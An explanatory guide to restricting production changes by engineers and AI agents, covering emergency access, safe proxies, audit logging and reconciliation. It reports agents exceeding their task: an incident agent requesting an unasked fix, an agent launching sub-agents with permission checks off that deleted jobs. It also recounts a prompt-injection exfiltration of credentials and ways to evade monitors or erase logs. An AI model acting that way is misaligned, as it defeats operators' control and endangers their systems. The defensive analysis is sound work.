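A fixed operation is easy to approve and audit because the person approving it knows exactly what will happen, and one line in the log records all of it. The team still has to rehearse each operation on every kind of target. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began when engineers used a prepared off switch on a new type of rule, although Cloudflare says the same switch had helped end several earlier incidents.

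A safe proxy is more flexible but harder to build well. A permitted command may do more than its name suggests. For example, `find` searches for files but can also delete them. Doyensec, whose staff test these systems for clients, therefore recommends restricting each command's options as well as the command itself. The proxy should also limit how fast changes happen, so that nobody can restart all 50 checkout servers at once.

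Doyensec also warns that if engineers can edit the list of authorised users through the proxy, an attacker who steals one engineer's login can edit it too. Approvals often arrive through a chat service, where an attacker may be able to fake or suppress them. The shop must make sure that an agent able to post in its chat can't post anything the proxy would accept as an approval. The log also needs careful handling, because a command's output may include passwords or customer data.

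A shell session gives a person a live command line on a machine, usually through a tool called SSH. The colleague who approves the session doesn't know which commands the person will run. Barrett and colleagues warn that an insider who knows the system can easily avoid many tools that record such sessions, and that even a full transcript can be hard to audit.

### Google's No Persons controls

Google uses all these kinds of access. It calls its controls on staff access to production "No Persons", or NoPe, and Google Cloud described them in detail in June 2024. The controls apply to production roles, the identities that run Google's services. A member of a role can read, change or delete all the data that the role owns and run programs with the role's authority.

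Under NoPe, engineers are only eligible for membership in a role. When they need the role, they request a temporary grant through a procedure Google calls access on demand and give a business reason. Another authorised person must approve the request, a step Google calls multi-party authorization. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. A grant typically lasts less than a day, and Google monitors what the engineer does with it.

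Safe proxies make most access grants unnecessary. An engineer can check a service's memory use without asking anyone, but needs a colleague's approval to shut the service down or to read or delete its data. If a team used to run the same few commands over SSH, Google prefers to replace them with a narrow interface that offers only those operations.

Most staff have no shell access to production machines. If a team can't predict which commands it will need, a proxy run by the security team checks each command's options, the reason for it and how often such commands have run. When a fault doesn't fit any written procedure, an engineer can still run an unusual command after a colleague approves it. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep shell access for the hardest faults, but they also need approval.

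Google allows one exception to the ban on unilateral access, for when its staff are locked out. It generates special SSH keys through a separate audited process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. When someone uses a key, Google logs the whole session. The exception makes sense because a lockout may disable the approval system. Storing the keys offline also keeps them away from agents, which can't physically retrieve them.

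Google regularly reviews how staff use temporary access, mainly to find tasks that need a better tool. A security team checks every grant of access to foundational services, the ones most critical to security. Google Cloud calls grants "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles but doesn't publish a number.

Google Cloud's June 2026 revision keeps these controls and reports that "most" production services now use the highest levels of NoPe, compared with "many other" services in the 2024 version. A risk register lists the approved exceptions. Google has also disabled core dumps, copies of a program's memory that engineers use to investigate crashes, because they can contain powerful secret keys. Google accepts that this makes some faults harder to diagnose.

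Requiring approval helps only if approvers feel free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may be reluctant to refuse a manager standing at her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independently audit a sample of approvals. They also note that attackers who can break into one company laptop can often break into others, including the approver's. For very risky operations, Google can show the request on the requester's phone and wait for her to confirm it. The shop could use the same method against agents, because an agent that controls an engineer's laptop could request access in her name but couldn't confirm it on her phone.

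### Overriding the deployment check

Binary Authorization for Borg normally refuses unreviewed software, but it also needs an override, because a fix may be too urgent for review or the check itself may fail and block every deployment. Developers override it by setting an emergency response flag when they deploy. According to Google, they must give a justification, and the program can then start even if nobody has reviewed its code or built it in the approved way.

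The system logs details of the job, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. The snapshot is essential because an emergency fix may otherwise exist only on one engineer's laptop. The system also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service.

Google's description of the flag mentions a justification but no second approval. If the flag works that way, it helps Google detect misuse but doesn't prevent it. For foundational services, the general ban on unilateral access presumably requires a second person as well.

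If the shop builds a similar override, it has to put the emergency fix through the pipeline before the next ordinary release undoes it. It should also warn the owner well before the override expires. Suppose the override lasts 24 hours and a checkout machine fails on the second day. The system tries to start the emergency version on another machine, the check blocks it, and checkout goes down again.

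### How much exposure temporary access removes

Take a company where 20 engineers have standing access. Each account can act on production for all 8,760 hours of the year, so together they have 175,200 account-hours of access. The company then switches to temporary grants and approves 15 a month, each lasting four hours:

$$\frac{15 \times 12 \times 4}{20 \times 8{,}760} = \frac{720}{175{,}200} \approx 0.4\%.$$

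If a thief steals a random engineer's login at a random moment, the chance that it has live access falls from 100% to about 0.4%.

This percentage measures the opportunity for harm rather than actual harm, because engineers with standing access don't work in production around the clock. If they work there 720 hours a year both before and after the switch, they will probably mistype as many commands as before. They might mistype more, because they now work there mainly in emergencies, when they are tired and in a hurry.

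An intruder who stays hidden on one engineer's laptop can also wait for a grant. The company approves 180 grants a year, or nine per engineer, so one will appear about every six weeks. An agent can do serious damage in far less than four hours; PocketOS lost its database in seconds. The calculation also gives an hour of access to the delivery page's text the same weight as an hour of access to the orders database, so narrower grants reduce the possible harm without changing the percentage.

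A grant can also give an agent access that nobody intended it to have. If an engineer receives the orders role while a coding agent is running under her login, the agent may be able to use the role too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher phished an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's saved cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The shop's engineers should use emergency access from a machine or account where no agent runs.

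### Anthropic's incident agent

Much of the work in an incident is reading logs quickly at inconvenient hours, an obvious job for an agent. Before deploying Anthropic's incident agent, Clinton's team asked what untrusted content it would read, what it could do, how bad the worst outcome would be, and whether staff could see its actions. The agent could write only Slack messages and new documents, so the worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel that was already restricted.

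After the company moved the incident agent to a new model in November 2025, it asked a coding agent for a fix that no person had requested. Staff later read the incident agent's reasoning log. The agent had noted that its assigned work was done and nobody was there, and had considered fixing the fault.

The limits on changing production held, because the coding agent could only propose a change for a person to review. Clinton says the worst the unplanned request could have produced was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. This is a little optimistic, because the coding agent could also have written a plausible but wrong fix, and a reviewer might have approved it during an outage.

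In its assessment, the team had not foreseen that a Slack message could start a code change. Permission to post messages was harmless while only people read them. That changed once a coding agent could read them too, although nobody had edited the incident agent's account. The new model was the first to use this route. A team should therefore reassess an agent's permissions whenever it connects another agent to the same channel, as well as when it changes the model.

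The team also classed the agent's inputs as trusted because they came from Anthropic's own logs and Slack. But logs often contain text from outsiders, such as the web address a visitor requested or a form entry that caused an error. An attacker could put an instruction in the shop's delivery-address field and cause an error that records it in the log for the incident agent to read. Unless the shop removes such text first, it should treat its logs as untrusted.

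Anthropic has since made these requests between agents a regular part of its incident work. Some of its agents also have much wider access. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service was now "routine", though the company would have rejected the idea a year earlier. It argued that failures had become less likely even as the damage a failure could do kept growing, and that the benefits now outweighed the risk if other limits contained the damage.

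Clinton's rule that an agent's environment should hold no credential worth stealing seems to conflict with that level of access. The two are compatible if the agents act through a proxy that keeps the credentials, or if the services are separate from the systems customers use. Anthropic did not specify which services it meant or how often an agent had taken one down. Its argument is reasonable for a tool whose loss would delay colleagues by an afternoon, but much weaker for the shop's orders database, where even a rare failure could permanently destroy records.

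### Whether an agent should receive emergency access

Barring agents from all emergency actions can slow recovery. An agent could return checkout to its previous version before the on-call engineer has opened her laptop. Commercial incident agents already do most of the preparation. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes one that starts investigating when an alert arrives, looks for the root cause and proposes a plan. AWS, which sells the product, reports that preview customers saw up to 94% accuracy in finding the cause, and now suggests automating the code fix too. Even at 94% accuracy, an agent would get the cause wrong in about three of every 50 incidents.

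Wider access is especially risky during an emergency because staff have relaxed some normal checks and know less than usual about what is happening. The agent itself may have caused the outage. If the shop automatically gave its agent wider access whenever checkout failed, an attacker could trigger that access by making checkout fail.

The shop can reasonably give an agent read-only data and a few fixed operations that are easy to reverse. The agent may also propose commands to the safe proxy, with a person approving each one that changes something. It should not receive temporary role membership, a shell session or the lockout keys, because any of these could let it run dozens of unchecked commands before anyone reacted. If a repair needs that much access, a person can do it with the agent's advice.

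Microsoft recommends running its Azure SRE Agent in Review mode in production, so that the agent proposes each action and a person approves or denies it. The agent also needs permission to access the resource. If its own identity has read-only access, it asks an administrator to let it use their permissions for the action. Microsoft says the agent returns to its own identity when the task is complete. Only administrators with a particular role can give this authorisation.

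The agent can run anything that Azure's command-line tool can, and Microsoft lets read-only commands run without approval. A read-only command may still print a stored password if the agent's identity has access to it, so the shop would have to limit that identity's permissions.

Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a user's test from August 2026, suggests that AWS limits its agent more tightly. An operator has to approve every change. The company gives the agent a role that caps its permissions, and each run receives permission only for the operations just approved. An agent approved to restart one server can't use that access to delete a database. The shop should choose this arrangement if it can, since borrowing an administrator's permissions may give an agent far more access than the task needs.

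The approver should be the engineer on call or the person leading the response. She needs to see the exact command and its target, because the agent's summary may omit something important. An engineer who approves her own agent's command is the only person involved. That is acceptable for a restart, but deleting data or changing permissions should require a second person, even at night.

Approvals also lose their value when there are too many. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Many of those requests were no doubt fine, but an engineer whose incident agent asks about every harmless command may approve a harmful one out of habit. The agent should run harmless reads without asking and present related changes as one plan, with each command written out.

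Each approval should expire after a fixed time, even if the task is unfinished, because a stalled task could otherwise keep its access indefinitely. The shop must also be able to end access early. Each session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, has its own token, which the company can cancel without locking out the user. Clinton describes other controls that remove access for a group, block changes to one connected service or disconnect every user's agents at once, including in sessions already running. He advises deciding in advance when to use each one.

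Cancelling a token doesn't undo what the agent did with it. A command that has already started may keep running, and the agent may have created a new key or scheduled a job for later. After every grant, the shop should look for new accounts, keys and scheduled jobs and remove any that the repair didn't need. It should also check for requests the agent sent to other agents, which may still be acting on them.

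### When the exception becomes the usual route

Cloudflare's firewall team could bypass staged release to respond quickly to attacks. By July 2019, it was handling a firewall change about every three hours, or 476 in 60 days, and its standard procedure allowed even non-urgent rules to bypass staged release.

The rule that caused the outage was a minor change, released in a trial mode that wouldn't have blocked any visitors. A colleague had approved it and it had passed its tests, so the staged release was the only check it skipped. A first stage limited to Cloudflare's employees would very probably have revealed the fault. Graham-Cumming promised staged releases for ordinary rules and kept the fast route for active attacks. But Cloudflare continued to release other kinds of configuration everywhere at once, and both of the late-2025 outages began that way.

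Emergency access can become routine in the same way. Barrett and colleagues warn that it can turn into "an everyday occurrence" if nobody examines its use carefully. The exposure figure can stay low even when grants are frequent. The company with 20 engineers approves a grant every two days, which is already a lot of emergencies, yet its exposure is only 0.4%. With ten times as many grants, it would still be only about 4%.

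The shop should therefore count emergency access grants and record the reason for each. At Google, a team may review the past week's emergency access at its regular meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens a resource she doesn't need. Google also ties each use to a structured reference, such as a ticket or customer case number, so a program can check whether the engineer looked at the right customer's data. A program couldn't check that from a free-text reason such as "urgent fix".

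When engineers repeatedly request emergency access for the same reason, they are usually missing a tool. If nine of the shop's 15 grants last month were for correcting delivery addresses, the shop can build a fixed operation that changes one address and logs the old value. If engineers use emergency access because an ordinary release takes two hours, the shop can add a faster lane to the pipeline. That lane might run only the most important tests and try the change on one server for ten minutes, but a colleague would still review the change.

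Emergency access can become routine more quickly with agents, because an agent can file a request every time a command fails. The shop should count agents' requests separately and allow only a few per incident. An agent that reaches the limit should stop and hand its findings to the engineer on call, who can then decide whether the incident needs wider access.

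## Testing whether the restriction holds

Under the shop's new rules, every change should reach production through the pipeline or under an emergency grant. The team may still have missed a route in its inventory or left an old token working. To find out, it has to look at what changed in production and trace each change back to an approval.

### What a log entry must contain

When the payment timeout changes, an investigator should be able to trace the new value back to the person who requested it. Usually no single system holds the whole trail. The cloud provider records the change, the pipeline records the deployment, the code host records the commit and its approver, and the agent's software records the task. These records need shared identifiers, or somebody will have to match them by timestamp.

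| Field | Entry for the timeout change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Release number, target, time and image hash | Which version did customers receive? |
| Commit | Full commit identifier | Exactly which code and settings changed? |
| Approver | The colleague's account and the version she approved | Did someone other than the operator agree? |
| Agent | The agent's own account and its model version | Which other changes might share the fault? |
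| Operator | The engineer's account | Who asked for the change? |
| Task | The original request and a link to the session log | Why did the agent make it? |

Some products already connect part of this trail. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit by its agent now carries a permanent link to the log of the session that produced it. GitHub also signs these commits. The shop would still have to link the commit to its approval and deployment.

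GitLab's composite identity for agents also lets auditors trace an agent's actions back to the operator, except when the agent runs on a schedule. For scheduled work, the shop should log who created the schedule and who last edited its instructions.

An agent that calls a connected service directly may leave no commit. According to Clinton, Claude Cowork can send a record of each call to a customer's security monitoring, giving the tool, the connected service, the parameters, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the user and the session. Cowork's activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, so a company that relies on those alone will miss it. The data sent to monitoring also includes prompt text by default, so it may contain customer data and needs restricted access.

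Approvals need a durable record too. Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, notes that some organisations delete chat messages after 60 to 90 days, along with any approvals in them. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends storing each exception with its approver and the policy version in force at the time. If the shop began in June to require two approvals for login changes, an auditor can see that a May change with one approval followed the policy at the time.

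### Keeping the log out of agents' reach

An agent that can edit the log can destroy the evidence of its own changes, even by accident. An agent told to free disk space, for instance, might delete old log files. The system that carries out a change should therefore write the log entry itself and immediately send a copy to a separate account, where agents and their operators can read it but not change it. Storage in that account should accept new entries but block edits and deletions until a fixed retention period ends.

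Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it, so that altering or removing an entry breaks the chain. The chain can't reveal that an entry was never written, so agents must also lack permission to turn logging off.

One setting can disable both a safeguard and its log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use stopped the filters from blocking messages and stopped the system from recording flagged traffic. An unauthorised production change could also go unnoticed if logging were off, though this incident didn't involve one. The shop can send a harmless test event through each system every hour and raise an alarm if the event doesn't reach the log.

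### Matching changes to approvals

In reconciliation, the team regularly repeats the log comparison that helped it build its inventory, and checks changes against emergency grants as well as approved deployments. The comparison has to start from production because a change that bypassed the process may well have no ticket. Sathyanarayanan warns auditors that a list from the ticketing system may not be enough. AWS suggests recording configuration changes in every account a company owns, which would provide the production records.

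A program takes each observed change and looks for a deployment with the same identifier and target. If it finds one, it checks that the commit had the required approvals. If there is no such deployment, it looks for an emergency grant that covers the same person, system and time. Matching by time alone is too loose. When a company releases 50 changes a day, many direct changes will happen within minutes of a legitimate one.

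At 50 changes a day, the shop makes 4,000 in 80 working days. Suppose the program matches 3,930 of them to reviewed deployments and 52 to emergency grants. The remaining 18, or 0.45%, match neither.

Some of those 18 may be harmless, such as automatic maintenance by the hosting company. Others may come from a scheduled program that nobody listed, or from an agent using an engineer's forgotten token. A person has to find the cause of each one. AWS's *Establish mechanisms to access, review, and monitor changes* advises tracking down changes made outside the process and reverting them. Before reverting a change, the shop should check what it does, since it may be an emergency fix that keeps checkout running.

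If the hosting company's maintenance appears every month, the team can add a rule to ignore it. The rule should specify the exact action, because a rule that ignores everything from the hosting company's interface would also hide a deleted database. Changes to these rules need the same review as other code changes.

The 52 emergency changes also need a second look. Access granted to correct delivery addresses doesn't justify changing a product's price, even if the same engineer made both changes within the same hour. Google's teams look for such mismatches when they review emergency access.

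The program should also check that every deployment the pipeline recorded appears in the production logs. If the pipeline recorded 3,960 successful deployments but only 3,930 appear in the logs, either 30 deployments failed silently or the logs are missing them. Logs that are missing approved changes are probably missing direct changes too.

### Testing the detector

Reconciliation found 18 unmatched changes, but it may have missed others. The shop can estimate how many it missed by deliberately making some direct changes and counting how many the program reports.

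A manager authorises ten harmless changes through the direct routes in the inventory. They might include a new label on a storage volume, a row in an empty database table and a switch for a feature that doesn't exist. An agent's account should make some of them. The staff who run the reconciliation don't know when the tests will happen, and a change counts as found if it appears on the unmatched list within a day. Because the shop has removed direct access, the testers need temporary permission. The matching program must not receive a record of that permission, or it will treat the tests as approved. The testers keep their own record and undo the changes afterwards.

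If the program finds 8 of the 10, the detection rate is 80%. Ten tests are very few, though, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The estimated number of direct changes is

$$\frac{\text{unmatched changes found}}{\text{detection rate}} = \frac{18}{0.8} = 22.5,$$

or about 23, which would mean the program missed around five. Using the unrounded ends of the interval gives a range of roughly 18 to 41.

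The calculation assumes that all 18 were real direct changes. If six turn out to be the hosting company's maintenance, the estimate falls to 15. The calculation also assumes that each direct change has the same chance of discovery, independently of the others. The range should be somewhat wider, because it reflects uncertainty about the detection rate but not the luck in which real changes the program found.

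Above all, the estimate assumes that unknown routes resemble the tested ones. That assumption may well be wrong, because the shop can test only the routes it knows about, and it is most likely to log those. A route missing from the inventory may have a detection rate of zero, even if the program does well on the others, so the true total could exceed 41.

The team should also look at which tests failed. If both missed changes were direct database queries, the program found all eight changes made by other routes and neither of those made by query, so the 80% average would not reflect its detection rate for any route. The team should turn on query logging and repeat the tests before estimating anything.

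More tests narrow the interval. Finding 32 of 40 also gives a detection rate of 80%, but the interval is about 64% to 91% and the estimated total is 20 to 28. Finding all ten of ten would still be consistent with a detection rate as low as 69%.

The shop should test its barriers as well as its detector. A tester should try each forbidden action from an agent's machine against a disposable target and confirm that every attempt fails. Doyensec recommends comparing a safe proxy's interfaces, because a command that the proxy refuses on the command line may get through its API. Testers can also send two requests at once to see whether together they exceed a limit that neither exceeds alone. If the proxy allows restarts only while most servers are healthy, testers can try to make failed servers look healthy. A tester should also enter emergency mode and check that the security team receives an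 alert.

### Finding access that nobody has used

Reconciliation can detect a direct route to production only after somebody uses it. It would not have flagged the token used to destroy PocketOS's database beforehand, because nobody had yet used that token to delete anything.

A permission review can find such a token before an agent does. The team lists everything each account and token can change, including through permissions inherited from a group, and whether it can grant itself more. The team then removes any permissions that the account or token hasn't used in the past 90 days, except for emergency access, which is supposed to be idle. The review should cover the whole period since the last one. Sathyanarayanan points out that a list of users on a single date won't show someone who gained and lost access between reviews.

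The team should also search for forgotten credentials where an agent might look, including old versions of files in the repository, build logs, wiki pages, chat messages and the machines that run agents. Scanning programs recognise the formats of common tokens and flag long random strings. Each provider's list of active tokens also helps, although Cline's list was empty while one of its old tokens still worked.

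The shop can also leave a decoy, a fake production token that gives no access but sends an alert when somebody tries it. An agent that tries the decoy has shown it will use a credential it wasn't given. If no alert comes, the shop can't conclude that its agents would leave a real token alone, because they may not have come across the decoy.

Drift is any difference between live infrastructure and its reviewed definition. Terraform can check for drift every night with read-only access by listing the changes it would make. After a day without releases, the list should be empty. The check covers only resources in the definition, so the team needs the provider's full list of resources to find a server that an agent created separately. The check also misses a setting that somebody changes and restores between checks, but a continuous record of changes would show both steps.

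### Measures to watch

Wolters Kluwer (2024) recommends reports of unauthorised changes and a count of emergency changes. The shop needs a few more measures, because incomplete logs can make those two look good.

| Measure | Bad value | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that match neither a deployment nor a grant | Any still unexplained after a week | A route missing from the inventory |
| Detection rate in tests | Two misses in a row on one route | That route's log is incomplete |
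| Time from a direct change to its discovery | More than a day | Nobody reads the results promptly |
| Deployments with no matching change in production | More than a handful a month | The production logs lose entries |
| Share of changes made under emergency grants | Three monthly rises in a row | The pipeline is too slow or a tool is missing |
| Accounts with standing permission to change production | Any without an owner and a written reason | Someone kept old access |
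| Refused attempts by agents | A sudden rise, or none for months | An agent is trying other routes, or refusals go unlogged |

Discovery time matters a great deal with agents. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations take 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider, and argues that responses measured in days are too slow for agents. A log doesn't help if people read it too late, and Anthropic's staff read the incident agent's log only after that agent had asked another agent for a fix.

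The person responsible for the number of unmatched changes shouldn't control the matching rules. Looser rules would reduce the number without changing anything in production.

### What SOC 2 and Sarbanes-Oxley audits test

A SOC 2 report gives an outside accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The criteria come from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body.

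According to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company should authorise, test, approve and document changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures, and have a process for emergency changes. The supporting points for a separate monitoring criterion include detecting unauthorised actions by authorised staff and checking that the detection tools work, so the shop's ten test changes would be useful evidence. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the supporting points now mention service accounts, which include those that agents use. Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) notes that the criteria themselves did not change.

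Under SOC 2, a company chooses its own controls. If the shop's stated control is that a colleague approves every pull request, the auditor will look for those approvals, often in a sample of changes. A random sample of 25 from the shop's 4,000 changes has about an 11% chance of including any of the 18 unmatched ones. If the auditor draws the sample from the code host's list of pull requests, it can't include a change that never had one.

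Settings can also change between an auditor's visits. Sathyanarayanan describes how an engineer who can edit a repository's rules could set the number of required reviewers to zero and merge without approval. If the engineer then restored the rule, a screenshot taken on the day of the audit would look correct. He recommends reading the repository's activity log and alerting all administrators whenever somebody changes a rule.

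The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applies to companies listed in the United States, has a narrower purpose. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees those companies' auditors, requires an auditor to test the controls that matter to the accuracy of the financial statements. If the shop were listed, its billing system would probably be in scope, but a leak of customers' addresses would mostly be outside it, however serious.

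Where the standard applies, asking staff about a control is never enough evidence by itself, and the strongest test is for the auditor to perform the control again. The auditor also can't conclude that a control works merely because the accounts contain no errors. By the same reasoning, a year without a known incident doesn't prove that a pipeline restriction holds.

Other provisions allow some direct changes. A control can count as effective despite some deviations, and the auditor doesn't have to search for problems less severe than a material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts. So the 18 unmatched changes might not affect the opinion. The opinion also applies to a particular date, so if the shop closed a direct route in September and the new control worked long enough to test, the auditor could give a clean opinion for December without testing the old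 control.

PCAOB also lets auditors rely on an earlier test of an automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company manages program changes well. An undetected direct change would undermine that reliance. PCAOB adds that an automated calculation may depend on a separate table, such as a list of interest rates. Similarly, a wrong delivery charge in the shop's configuration store can produce wrong bills even if nobody has touched the code.

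### What outsiders can verify

For open-source software, an outsider can often see who approved a change and can check a release's provenance if the publisher supplies it. A commercial service's production logs are private, so its customers must rely on audit reports, post-mortems and the company's own statements. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, but customers can ask for them. Wolters Kluwer advises reading the section on controls that the customer must provide. A hosting company could have a clean report even if its customer keeps a powerful token in a shared file. A customer can also ask how many production changes had no matching approval, how many test changes the supplier made, and how many of those it detected.

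METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and developers' safety claims, has seen more of the AI companies' internal evidence than most outsiders. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary, describes METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. That is a broader subject than production access. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement on some points because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the Anthropic report it reviewed relies substantially on non-public evidence.

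### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its own agents. Its stated policy is that they write code on isolated machines without production keys. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, one monitor of AI use inside the company checks 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the sampling is random, a harmful call in that other traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 such calls in the sample is about 18%. Researchers manually review about 50 cases a week.

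The same summary describes a failure on a route outside this monitoring, which detection tests on the logged routes would not have revealed. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

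A staff member from METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise tested whether the monitors could be evaded, but not whether agents could change production without approval.

OpenAI uses another AI system to check its internal coding agents after each session, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The system reads the agents' actions and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. Because the check happens after the session, it can reveal a direct change to production but can't prevent it. The agents can access "select company systems", which may or may not include production. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused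 internal access to a long-running model after failures that its evaluations had missed. The company restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and it also turned the observed failures into new tests.

Google's most detailed policy covers its staff. Besides monitoring temporary access, Google Cloud records each SSH attempt on the target machine and at a central proxy, so an intruder who erased the machine's log would still leave the proxy's copy. Google Cloud concedes that detection is "inherently reactive" and that attackers can evade it, so it also removes access. Google's reliability engineers want agents to meet the same security requirements as people, but this is also a policy and doesn't show that agents meet them.

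| Company | Stated policy | Internal measurement | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding agents work apart from production keys, and people review their changes | Monitoring coverage by type of traffic, and accounts of failures | METR's three-week attack on the monitoring, and its pilot assessment |
| OpenAI | An AI system reviews coding agents' sessions | Failures seen during internal use | METR's pilot assessment |
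| Google | No standing access for staff to sensitive services, and equal requirements for agents | One team's manual access halved in a year, reported in 2022 | METR's pilot assessment, covering Google DeepMind |

Anthropic's record looks the worst of the three partly because Anthropic has published more of its failures. None of the companies appears to have published how many production changes its agents made without approval, or an outside audit that looked for such changes.
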